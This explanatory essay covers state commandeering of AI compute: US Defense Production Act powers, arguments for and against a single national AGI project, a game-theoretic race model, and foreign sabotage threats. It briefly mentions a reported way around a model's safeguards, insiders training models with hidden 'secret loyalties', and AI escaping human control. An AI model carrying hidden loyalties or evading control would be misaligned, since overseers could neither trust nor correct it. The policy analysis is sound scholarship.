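# State commandeering of AI compute: feasibility and safety consequences

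## What commandeering compute means and who proposes it

Commandeering compute means compelling private companies to put their AI hardware at a government's disposal. This can range from ordering a chip factory to serve the government before its other customers to seizing a data center. As of December 2026, no state has done this to the developers of the most advanced AI models, but the idea has spread from essays and online forums to the recommendations of an official US commission. Some supporters hope to beat China to a decisive technology, while others want to take that technology away from a handful of rich companies.

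### The hardware, and why a state would want it

Compute means the processing power that trains and runs AI models, or the chips that supply it. Factories called fabs make these chips on silicon wafers. The most advanced fabs are mostly in Taiwan, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Data centers are buildings or campuses that hold many thousands of chips, along with the power lines, cooling and cabling that let them work as one machine.

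A developer makes a new model through a training run, in which chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months. After each step, the chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that its next predictions are slightly better. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, and both training one and running it for millions of users take a great deal of compute.

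Most of these ingredients are hard for a state to keep control of. Researchers can take training methods with them in their heads, and a thief can carry out model weights on a few disks. Chips are easier to control because they are physical, expensive, easy to count and useless without power. Few companies own them in large numbers. The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organization, expects frontier development to stay with a small number of actors because it needs so much capital, talent and energy. If that is right, a government could reach most of its country's frontier compute with orders to a few companies.

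Whoever runs the data center also gets some say over the models inside it. In 2026 Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned US officials about a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, and the government temporarily restricted access to the model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay written soon afterwards, suggests on the strength of this episode that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. (Hardware is not sufficient, of course. A government that took the data centers and lost the engineers would own a lot of idle chips.)

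### From priority order to ownership

State control of private industry comes in steps, and the steps differ in how much of the owner's position the state takes over.

A priority order requires a supplier to fill the government's order before its other orders. The supplier still gets paid and runs its own plant. In the United States, the power to issue these orders comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A priority order for compute could send the next batch of chips to a government project or put a government training run at the head of a cloud company's queue.

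Allocation goes further, because the government decides who receives a scarce good at all and on what conditions. An official allocating AI chips could give one developer most of next year's supply and its rival none, without the state buying any chips.

A government can use its weight as a customer to ask for contract conditions such as early access to models, security clearances for staff, or freedom to use a model as it likes. Anthropic sold its models to the Pentagon on the condition that they not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A dispute followed in early 2026 over whether a vendor may set such limits for a state.

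An equity stake makes the government a part-owner. By November 2026 Washington held stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). It started in August 2025 by buying 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, largely with grants it had already promised the company. It may take stakes in AI developers next. According to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), OpenAI offered the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50 percent of the large AI companies. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the Sanders bill, but Trump hinted that he favors public stakes, as Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

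When a state operates a private facility, the owners keep legal title but government managers decide what the facility does. The US government did something close to this in 2008, when a federal regulator took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while private shareholders kept their shares. In a data center, the same technicians might stay on while the government chooses which training runs they start.

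Ownership is the last step. The state takes title to the assets or to the whole company, usually with compensation.

How far a government has gone along these steps is a poor measure of how much compute it gets. A single priority order might redirect a great many chips in a month, while a 5 percent stake redirects none by itself. The effect of a stake depends on the rights that come with it, which can be considerable. The Trump administration, for example, used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Contracts and equity deals are also at least formally voluntary, so they count as commandeering only where the company signs because it fears something worse.

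### Soft nationalization

Analysts who expect the United States to stay on the middle steps call the process soft nationalization. In this account the government gains control one lever at a time while the companies remain private. It might begin by requiring developers to report their large computing clusters, then place permanent liaison officials inside the companies, as the nuclear regulator places resident inspectors at power plants. It might later demand security clearances for key researchers, seats on boards, or approval before any training run above a certain size. Compute has its own set of levers: usage caps, permits to own advanced chips, a central body that approves large allocations, and at the far end public ownership of some or all major clusters. No sharp line separates regulation from nationalization along this path. (Some critics use the term more narrowly, for equity stakes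 and profit-sharing deals.)

The Cairo Review essay puts similar measures in a sequence. The first is visibility, through reporting and testing. The second is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over risky releases. The third is operational integration, which includes classified development, government-directed allocation of capacity, and priority access to hardware and power. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes. In mid-2026 the United States was still near the start of this sequence. A June executive order set up a voluntary 30-day window for the government to test models before release, and it rejected licensing.

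China's government already steers private developers through model registration, procurement and administrative guidance, and its state-owned enterprises build large compute platforms. Because the state supplies compute, it has less need to seize it. The essay therefore judges that Beijing is further from formal nationalization than many Americans assume, but closer than Washington to steering its developers in practice.

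There are several reasons to doubt that full consolidation, meaning the merger of all frontier developers into one state-owned body, will happen. The industry is far larger than nuclear research was in 1940, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI teams are so integrated with the rest of the business that a government could hardly buy out one without damaging the other. A takeover would also raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that courts would be slow to settle. Many policymakers credit competition for the American lead in AI and would hesitate to abolish it. Milder measures may also give national security officials most of what they want, just as governments protect the secrets of a bomber without owning the power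 stations and steel mills that their armed forces depend on.

These points carry different weight when the target is compute. Google's size is a strong reason not to buy the company but a weak reason not to order its data centers to run a government job first, because that requires no purchase and leaves the company intact. The comparison with electricity also holds only if an AI model is a general input that others must build into weapons and tools. If a model arrives nearly usable as a weapon, the bomb is a closer comparison. All of these arguments apply to a government with time to weigh costs, and those who expect gradual control generally accept that a sudden leap in capability or a shock from abroad could change the calculation.

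### How the idea reached Washington

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a government AI project for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Aschenbrenner thought a joint venture was more likely than literal nationalization. Defense contracts would bind cloud companies, AI developers and the government together, and the developers would agree more or less voluntarily to merge. No such project was publicly known in December 2026, though his forecast runs through 2028.

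Five months after the essay, the idea appeared in an official document, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The first recommendation is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress and cannot order anything itself. Its members unanimously approved the report containing this recommendation, as the chairman noted in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

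The Commission proposed two measures under that heading. One would give the executive branch money and authority for broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The other would have the secretary of defense give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the top grade in the system the Pentagon uses to rank its orders. According to The Decoder, a news site, the rating marks programs of the highest national priority. A supplier with a DX order for chips or servers would have to fill it before lower-rated and ordinary orders. The Commission did not ask for seizure, state ownership or a merger of the companies, though the phrase "Manhattan Project" might suggest them.

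### The positions in 2026

Advocates of a state project cite espionage and the race with China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated the leading American developers, and that the stakes of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, are too high to accept this. Advocates argue that only the state can guard the model weights and data centers and combine a country's best researchers and its chips in one effort.

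Those who favor gradual control think nobody knows enough yet to choose a final arrangement. A strategy paper from the research organization RAND, summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), recommends that the United States spend now to keep its options open. The country should find out who has how much compute, build the expertise to regulate, and prepare "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

Defenders of AI development by many private firms reject even government equity stakes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the American lead came from many firms trying different approaches, and that officials who co-own AI would favor certain firms and protect them. Thierer also fears for free speech, since a government with influence over the models would have influence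 over their output. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

Some on the left argue for public ownership on democratic grounds. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that "oligarchs" should not control a weapon of mass destruction on which people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend. When readers mistook the column for a call for a bailout, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, that the issue is sovereignty, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take over the companies. Others on the left add that state ownership is not enough. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned AI industry too.

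Ackerman and the advocates of a race could support the same seizure, but they would disagree over whether to use the data centers to train a larger model as fast as possible. Support for nationalization is therefore a poor guide to what a government would do with the compute.

### What would have to be true

Every position described here, including Thierer's, depends on claims about what would happen if a state tried to commandeer compute. The most basic are practical claims about whether a government has the legal power to take fabs and data centers, and whether they would keep working afterward. A chip plant that loses its foreign suppliers, or a cluster that loses its engineers, is worth much less.

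The rest concern safety. Safety culture means the habits and incentives that determine whether an organization puts safety ahead of output when the two conflict. The managers of a single project with no domestic rival might feel free to slow down, or they might feel the pressure of a war. Secrecy would make weights harder to steal but would also make it easier to hide mistakes. Oversight might improve if elected officials were in charge, or get worse if courts, journalists and competitors could no longer see what the project was doing. Pooling several companies' compute in one project would allow larger training runs, which might produce bigger capability jumps, meaning bigger gains in what AI can do between one safety check and the next.

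All the evidence on these matters is indirect, because no state has yet commandeered AI compute. Statutes set out what a president may order, but no president has tested them on a frontier training run. The American factories that governments redirected in the world wars made shells and aircraft, whose production tolerates disruption better than chip production does. State nuclear and weapons programs have long records of accidents and secrecy, but their product, unlike an AI model, could not be copied onto a disk. Estimates of what pooled compute would achieve extend past trends to an untested scale. Research on the safety of a state project also relies on hypothetical scenarios, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) does in proposing seven safety features.

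## Arguments and models about one state project versus several private ones

A government can take control of compute without merging the companies that were using it. Many advocates still want a merger because they think a single state-led project would be safer than a race between a country's frontier developers. Supporters and opponents both argue from premises about rivalry, security and power, and a few researchers have represented the rivalry in a small mathematical model.

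### Aschenbrenner's case for a single project

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim in *Situational Awareness* descriptive: he expects a government project whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls it the only sane option, and his reasons, which he spreads over several chapters, fit together roughly like this:

1. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence, and perhaps of only months, would give a country a decisive military advantage.
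2. China can compete for that lead, by building more power plants and data centers than the United States and by stealing American weights and methods.
3. Private companies cannot keep their secrets from a determined foreign state. Only a government can.
4. Making superintelligence safe may require slowing down at critical moments. A country can afford that only with a large lead, and competing companies are unlikely to slow down together.
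5. So the United States should bring its researchers and chips into one government-led project, and do it early.

For the first premise, the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* relies on the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligent researchers to squeeze a century of weapons development into less than a decade, so that a short lead in AI would become a long lead in arms. The war is decent evidence that decades of lead are decisive. It is no evidence at all for the squeezing, which carries most of the premise and which slow factories or slow field tests could spoil. (Aschenbrenner grants that there will be frictions, but thinks the advantage would be decisive without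 any godlike advances.)

The evidence on security is more concrete, though it describes 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner reports that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind had rated its own protection of model weights at level 0, on a scale where defense against the most capable states requires level 4. An unnamed security expert estimated that even after a private crash program to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that bringing the chance down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". A state can vet employees, jail leakers and put soldiers around a building. It can also solve an incentive problem. A security measure that slows research by 10 percent hurts a company that adopts it alone, even if the country gains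 by keeping its secrets.

The fourth premise is that a larger lead leaves more room for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines a project that stops for six months during a rapid takeoff, or moves a large share of its compute from making models stronger to making them controllable. It could do this and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months, and he expects that the United States would then race on with no margin for safety. He does not trust a treaty to help, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a situation that changes every week.

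Aschenbrenner finds it absurd that a chief executive should control what may be the most powerful weapon ever made. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at the first test.

The weak step is from the third premise to the conclusion. If companies need the state's help with security, the state can help several of them at once, as it already protects the secrets of competing defense contractors. The need for a coordinated pause is a better reason for a single decision-maker, but a regulator with the power to stop every large training run would also be a single decision-maker. Secrecy helps only if it protects something hard to reproduce. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an objection to Aschenbrenner's analogy with the atomic bomb, asks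 which difficult step the United States could keep China from reproducing. Its author, who works at an AI startup, rules out scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out longer tasks, because a few engineers at the startup built effective scaffolding in a few months.

The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked Aschenbrenner's predictions as of May 2026 and found most of the technical ones fulfilled, supported or on track. But most of his political proposals had so far made no progress, or policy had moved in the opposite direction. Export controls, for example, had loosened.

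### Forethought's analysis

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson start from the same possibility and come out, tentatively, on the other side. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note, they ask what would change if the United States merged its AGI developers or shut down all but the leader. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

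A single state project would reduce domestic racing because it would have no domestic competitors. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that racing would fall much compared with a well-regulated industry. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation could slow a private race. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for flaws in rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

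They accept part of Aschenbrenner's argument about racing with China, that a country with a longer lead has less reason to rush, so pooling compute could buy time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the US down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and less varied research could also reduce the gain from the extra chips. And a government that founds a project to beat China may find it hard to pause that project later, even with a comfortable lead, which would make it less likely that the extra time is used for safety.

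Their largest worry is power. A single project would hold more resources than any one company, and no domestic competitor would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI relative to the project. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, if only because there is just one president to deal with. All this would make a coup easier, in their view. Insiders could train the models to have secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases toward a small group, and there would be fewer outside experts to notice. (They concede in a footnote that fierce competition could help a chief executive get away with the same thing, by supplying an excuse to skip the checks.)

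Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that constitutional checks already restrain a government with nuclear weapons. Hadshar and Davidson think designers could build in safeguards, such as a rule that lets many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but they worry that a powerful project could easily abandon such rules. Companies with competitors lose customers if they stop selling good products, but a monopoly that broke its policy of sharing models would not face that pressure.

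Centralizing AI development could make model weights easier or harder to protect. A single project has fewer separate systems to defend and more money to defend them with. If there are five companies, a thief needs to breach only the least protected one that has a model worth stealing. But with a national project, foreign intelligence services would know exactly where to look, and they might attack earlier and more heavily. Some vulnerabilities also increase with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than several smaller ones. Forethought concludes that centralizing is more likely to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the most skill and would have the strongest motive.

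The two authors judge a single project "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they stress how unsure they are. They list what would change their minds: proof that a government can secure one project but not several, a failure of domestic regulation, a Chinese response weaker than the American speedup, or a convincing design for restraining a single project. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. I suspect this estimate matters more to their conclusion than anything else in the note, because a reader who thinks AI will probably escape human control has much less reason to worry about which people would otherwise have controlled it.

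Hadshar and Davidson also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs push toward fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support two. A government could keep the leading developer from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Officials can also be deeply involved through contracts without merging the companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one version they like, a central body would do only the initial training and the safety tests, and private companies would do the rest.

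Readers of a forum copy, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, raised an argument that the note had left out. One commenter compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems, with each extra project adding draws. If attack is easier than defense, a single misaligned system could ruin everything, and an aligned system built three months earlier would not help much. For example, if each project independently had a 10 percent chance of producing a catastrophic system, five projects would have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one.

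One of the note's authors replied that a single careful company might make the whole field safer. It could find a way to align AI and share it, produce hard evidence that normal training leads to power-seeking, or show that safe development can be profitable. If each project has a 40 percent chance of such a success, five independent projects have a 92 percent chance of at least one. The commenter estimated that these achievements, if they happened, would have about a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk, and doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. The author thought that for the next few years the benefit of careful companies would far outweigh the harm from reckless ones, but that this could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. The disagreement is partly about timing and partly about whether safety methods would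 spread between companies before one of them causes a disaster.

### A model of the race

Most of these arguments depend on how competitors respond to one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned that part into mathematics. Their model works in steps:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ* (the Greek letter mu). A high *μ* means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.
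2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

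In a Nash equilibrium of the model, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

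With four teams, three American and one Chinese, and with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 1/(0.5 × 4) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01 from that level, it gains 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 from a higher chance of winning and loses 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025 from a higher chance of disaster, so it has no reason to change its safety level.

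If the three American teams merge, leaving two teams with the same enmity, the safety level rises to 1 and the risk falls to zero. Each team now expects to win half the time, so its own recklessness is much more likely to hurt it. But the merger might alarm China, and China's reaction might alarm the Americans. If enmity doubles to 1 as a result, the safety level drops back to 0.5 and the risk returns to 50 percent. Only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters in this version of the model, so halving the number of teams and doubling the enmity cancel out.

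Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With the same numbers, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Four teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 68% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 61% | 42% | 67% |

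If enmity stays the same, merging lowers the risk in every row. If enmity doubles, merging leaves the risk unchanged in the first row, lowers it by about a point in the second, and raises it in the third, where the break-even enmity is about 0.86. Knowing the teams' relative positions can increase the risk, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a competitor is close, has a stronger reason to gamble. Secrecy might therefore lower the risk in the model, although the authors warn that it also hinders trust.

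The third row contains something close to Aschenbrenner's argument about leads. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team wins, but the second team limits how safe the leader can be. If the leader has a capability lead of *Δ* and a safety level of *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ* to overtake. It has no reason to do so as long as letting the leader win is worth at least as much to it, so the highest safety level the leader can keep is *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4. Doubling the lead raises it to 0.8, and doubling enmity as well brings it back to 0.4.

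All these examples unrealistically use the same enmity for every pair of teams. An American company presumably minds a domestic competitor's success less than China's. The paper mentions different levels of enmity as a possible refinement. A simple way to add them is to assume two American and two Chinese teams, with an enmity of 0.2 inside each country and 0.65 across the border. Each team then faces an average enmity of 0.5, and if nobody knows any capabilities, the risk is again 50 percent. If both countries merge their teams and attitudes stay the same, the risk falls only to 23 percent, because the mergers remove the milder domestic rivalries but leave the more hostile one between the countries. If cross-border enmity then rises to 1, the whole gain disappears.

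The result also depends heavily on *μ*. At *μ* = 0.1, where skill hardly matters, merging four teams into two while enmity stays at 0.5 lowers the risk from 95 to 90 percent in the first version of the race. At *μ* = 2, the risk is already zero before the merger because all four teams choose complete safety.

### How rivals might react

Published answers to whether merging private AI projects into one state project would make foreign governments more hostile are mostly informed guesses. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect a US national project to alarm other countries. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They write that China might see the project as a program to build powerful weapons, and might respond by joining the arms race or threatening sabotage.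 They think a lightly regulated private industry would look more like business as usual.

They rate the national project as a high risk for war, loss of control over AI, and lasting authoritarian rule, and as a low risk only for misuse by malicious actors. They rate today's light-touch approach as a high risk for loss of control and misuse, and a medium risk for war and authoritarian rule. In their judgment, then, nationalizing the race would reduce misuse, increase the danger of war and authoritarian rule, and leave the danger of losing control about the same. These ratings are their own judgments, not statistical estimates, and they favor a different policy.

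Still, Barnett and Scher see one advantage in consolidation, which is that a government that later decided to slow or halt AI development would have fewer developers to coordinate. A national project that found its own strategy too dangerous could also switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt. This would be difficult, since the people in charge would have to notice the danger and then give up power. Barnett and Scher are also less sure than Forethought that having many private developers would spread power. Competing companies could still produce extreme inequality, and a group that wanted to seize power could use methods such as extortion.

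Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, reached a similar view of foreign reactions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which compares private projects, national projects, and a partnership of the United States with allies and companies. It ranks the national project first for security but last for peacefulness, for avoiding an adversarial race, and for resistance to misuse by its own government. Private projects rank last for legitimacy, security and safety. The allied partnership ranks first on most criteria but is the least feasible. If Belfield is right, commandeering by one country alone improves security but increases hostility, the same trade-off as in the worked example.

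Sabotage is the most extreme reaction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Barnett and Scher explain it, countries that fear a rival's AI threaten to disrupt its development, first with cyberattacks and corrupted models, and later perhaps with strikes on data centers or chip supply chains. A bid for dominance would then defeat itself by giving other states a reason to stop it. Aschenbrenner also concedes, in a footnote to his chapter on the race, that countries will have a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before anyone pulls irreversibly ahead. He proposes guarding the data centers and, once an American victory looks certain, offering China a deal that makes a last-ditch attack less attractive.

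Barnett and Scher doubt that threats of sabotage would hold a rival back for long. A state would have to detect a dangerous project and act before it finished in secret. That may be feasible while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but it would get harder if developers needed only a small amount of further training on an existing model. Victims would also learn from each attack and fix the weakness it used, so the attackers may run out of methods. Security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments in, which is an odd goal. Bombing a data center would be a drastic step for leaders who are not already at war, though states have used cyberattacks against the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea.

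A government that expected superintelligence to disarm it would have reason to sabotage a private company's cluster as well as a state project. Keeping AI development private reduces the risk of sabotage only if foreign governments see it as ordinary commerce, and they have less reason to do so as companies take on more military work.

### The assumptions that decide the result

Armstrong and colleagues made modeling choices that favor merging. They assume a team can make its AI completely safe by working slowly enough, so every disaster in the model comes from haste. If nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, a patient monopoly could fail too, and fewer independent teams would be looking for the mistake. They also count the winner's success as a good outcome whatever the winner does with it, so the model's good outcomes could include the coup that worries Hadshar and Davidson.

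Another modelling choice biases the result against merging. The model draws a merged team's capability from the same range as any other team's, so the three American companies gain no capability by combining their chips. A fairer test would give them a larger lead, but how much larger depends on the gain from pooled compute, which is an engineering estimate that the model can't provide.

Enmity is harder to estimate, because no one has a way of measuring it. An analyst cannot learn from any survey or treaty that the enmity between Washington and Beijing is 0.5, let alone that a merger would raise it to 0.86. Historical cases can suggest whether rivals tend to react strongly, but they do not provide values on the model's scale. For the leader who could maintain a safety level of 0.4, the same formula gives a new level of 0.73 if an analyst assumes that a merger would double the American lead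 and raise enmity by a tenth, but 0.22 if the analyst assumes that it would raise the lead by a tenth and double enmity.

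## What the law allows a government to take

A president who wanted to pool several companies' compute would need legal authority for each step. American law gives presidents broad power to direct what private companies make and whom they serve first, but much less power to take the companies' property.

Most of the directing power comes from the DPA, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Three of the act's seven original titles survive: Title I on priority orders and allocation, Title III on financial incentives, and Title VII on definitions and various other powers. All three depend on the term "national defense", which Congress has broadened with additions including emergency preparedness in 1994, protection of infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Presidents have used the act for missiles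 and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They could easily use it for frontier AI.

### Priority orders and compelled contracts

Title I authorizes priority orders. Under federal regulations, agencies issue these by putting a priority rating and a delivery date on a contract. The supplier must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for an AI cluster would extend from the server maker to American suppliers of chips, memory and transformers. The order would not bind a fab in Taiwan, but an American chip company would have to use the chips it receives from the fab to fill the order before serving other buyers.

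A cloud company could receive the same kind of order. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this queue-jumping, in which the government buys what everyone else buys but gets it sooner. He regards the power as well established, and the Pentagon regularly uses it for software and IT services. Suppose a cloud company rents out clusters of 50,000 chips by the month. An agency could place a rated order for one cluster at the regular price, and the company would have to make a commercial tenant wait. The DPA protects the company from paying damages to that tenant.

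Title I also lets the president make a company accept a defense contract if he finds it capable of doing the work, so a cloud company could not turn down a Pentagon order just because it didn't want the work. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large cloud company, but the prison term might deter its executives.

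### Allocation and the civilian market

The allocation power is broader. It reaches services and facilities as well as materials, and the president may use it "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix*. The regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. It could hold back 40 percent of a cluster for a government training run.
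- A directive tells a company to do something or to stop doing it. It could halt work on the company's own next model.
- An allotment caps how much of a resource may go to a particular use, such as the number of chips for commercial chatbots.

A series of directives could make several companies' data centers operate almost as a single project while every building remained privately owned. But officials have little experience with such orders. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. It has barely used the allocation power since then, as James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented. The main exception was the pandemic, when two administrations redirected medical supplies.

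The president may use Title I of the act "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only if he makes two findings. The first is that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". The second is that defense needs "cannot otherwise be met without creating a significant dislocation" of normal civilian distribution, severe enough to "create appreciable hardship". A president could probably make both findings for advanced AI chips.

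*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes these findings as necessary for any use of Title I, but the statute's wording requires them only for control of the civilian market. A historical note in the U.S. Code supports this narrower reading. According to the note, Congress in 1953 kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production and generally ended them for the civilian market, except in such shortages. On this reading, a president could give a government training run priority over other customers' orders without any finding, but would need both findings to ration chips across the country.

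The condition also mentions only "material", but the allocation power covers services and facilities too. Chips are plainly material, but the government could argue that cloud computing is a service and that it may therefore ration cloud time without the findings. Cloud companies could reply that the act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use.

A separate section forbids hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may stockpile more of it than what the U.S. Code calls the "reasonable demands" of business or personal use. If chips were designated, whether a developer could buy them two years ahead of need would depend on what counts as reasonable.

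### Money and information

Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The government could use it to help a company build a fab or a cluster by promising to buy the output. It also lets the government install its own equipment in private plants, so an agency could own racks of chips inside a company's data center. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA money for fiscal 2027. But under current law, purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix one industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, unless the president waives the limit in an emergency. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, $50 million would buy 1,250 chips.

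Congress has started to worry about the government's growing role as a shareholder. In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed an oversight board and regular briefings for the Pentagon's equity investments (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. His successor rescinded the order, but another president could use the same power to ask companies how many chips they own, where the chips are and who is renting them. Officials would need this information to allocate compute sensibly.

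Title VII also covers voluntary agreements between companies and the government. Companies that coordinate under an approved agreement get a defense against antitrust suits. Developers willing to pool their clusters for a state project could therefore do so with much less legal risk than in a private deal.

### The missing power and the steel seizure

Title II of the original 1950 act let the president requisition property, which means taking it and paying for it. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate loans. It formally repealed all four in 2009, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2023). Ackerman's suggestion that the government could use the DPA to take over the AI companies therefore fits the original act better than the version in force in 2026.

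The leading case on seizure dates from the few years when Title II was in force. In April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills so that the troops in Korea would not run short of weapons. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the United States. Truman's lawyers considered Title II too slow and cumbersome, so he relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

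Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's authority for a seizure must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The president's power to command the armed forces did not include taking over mills to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Congress had considered a seizure power for labor disputes in 1947 and rejected it. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

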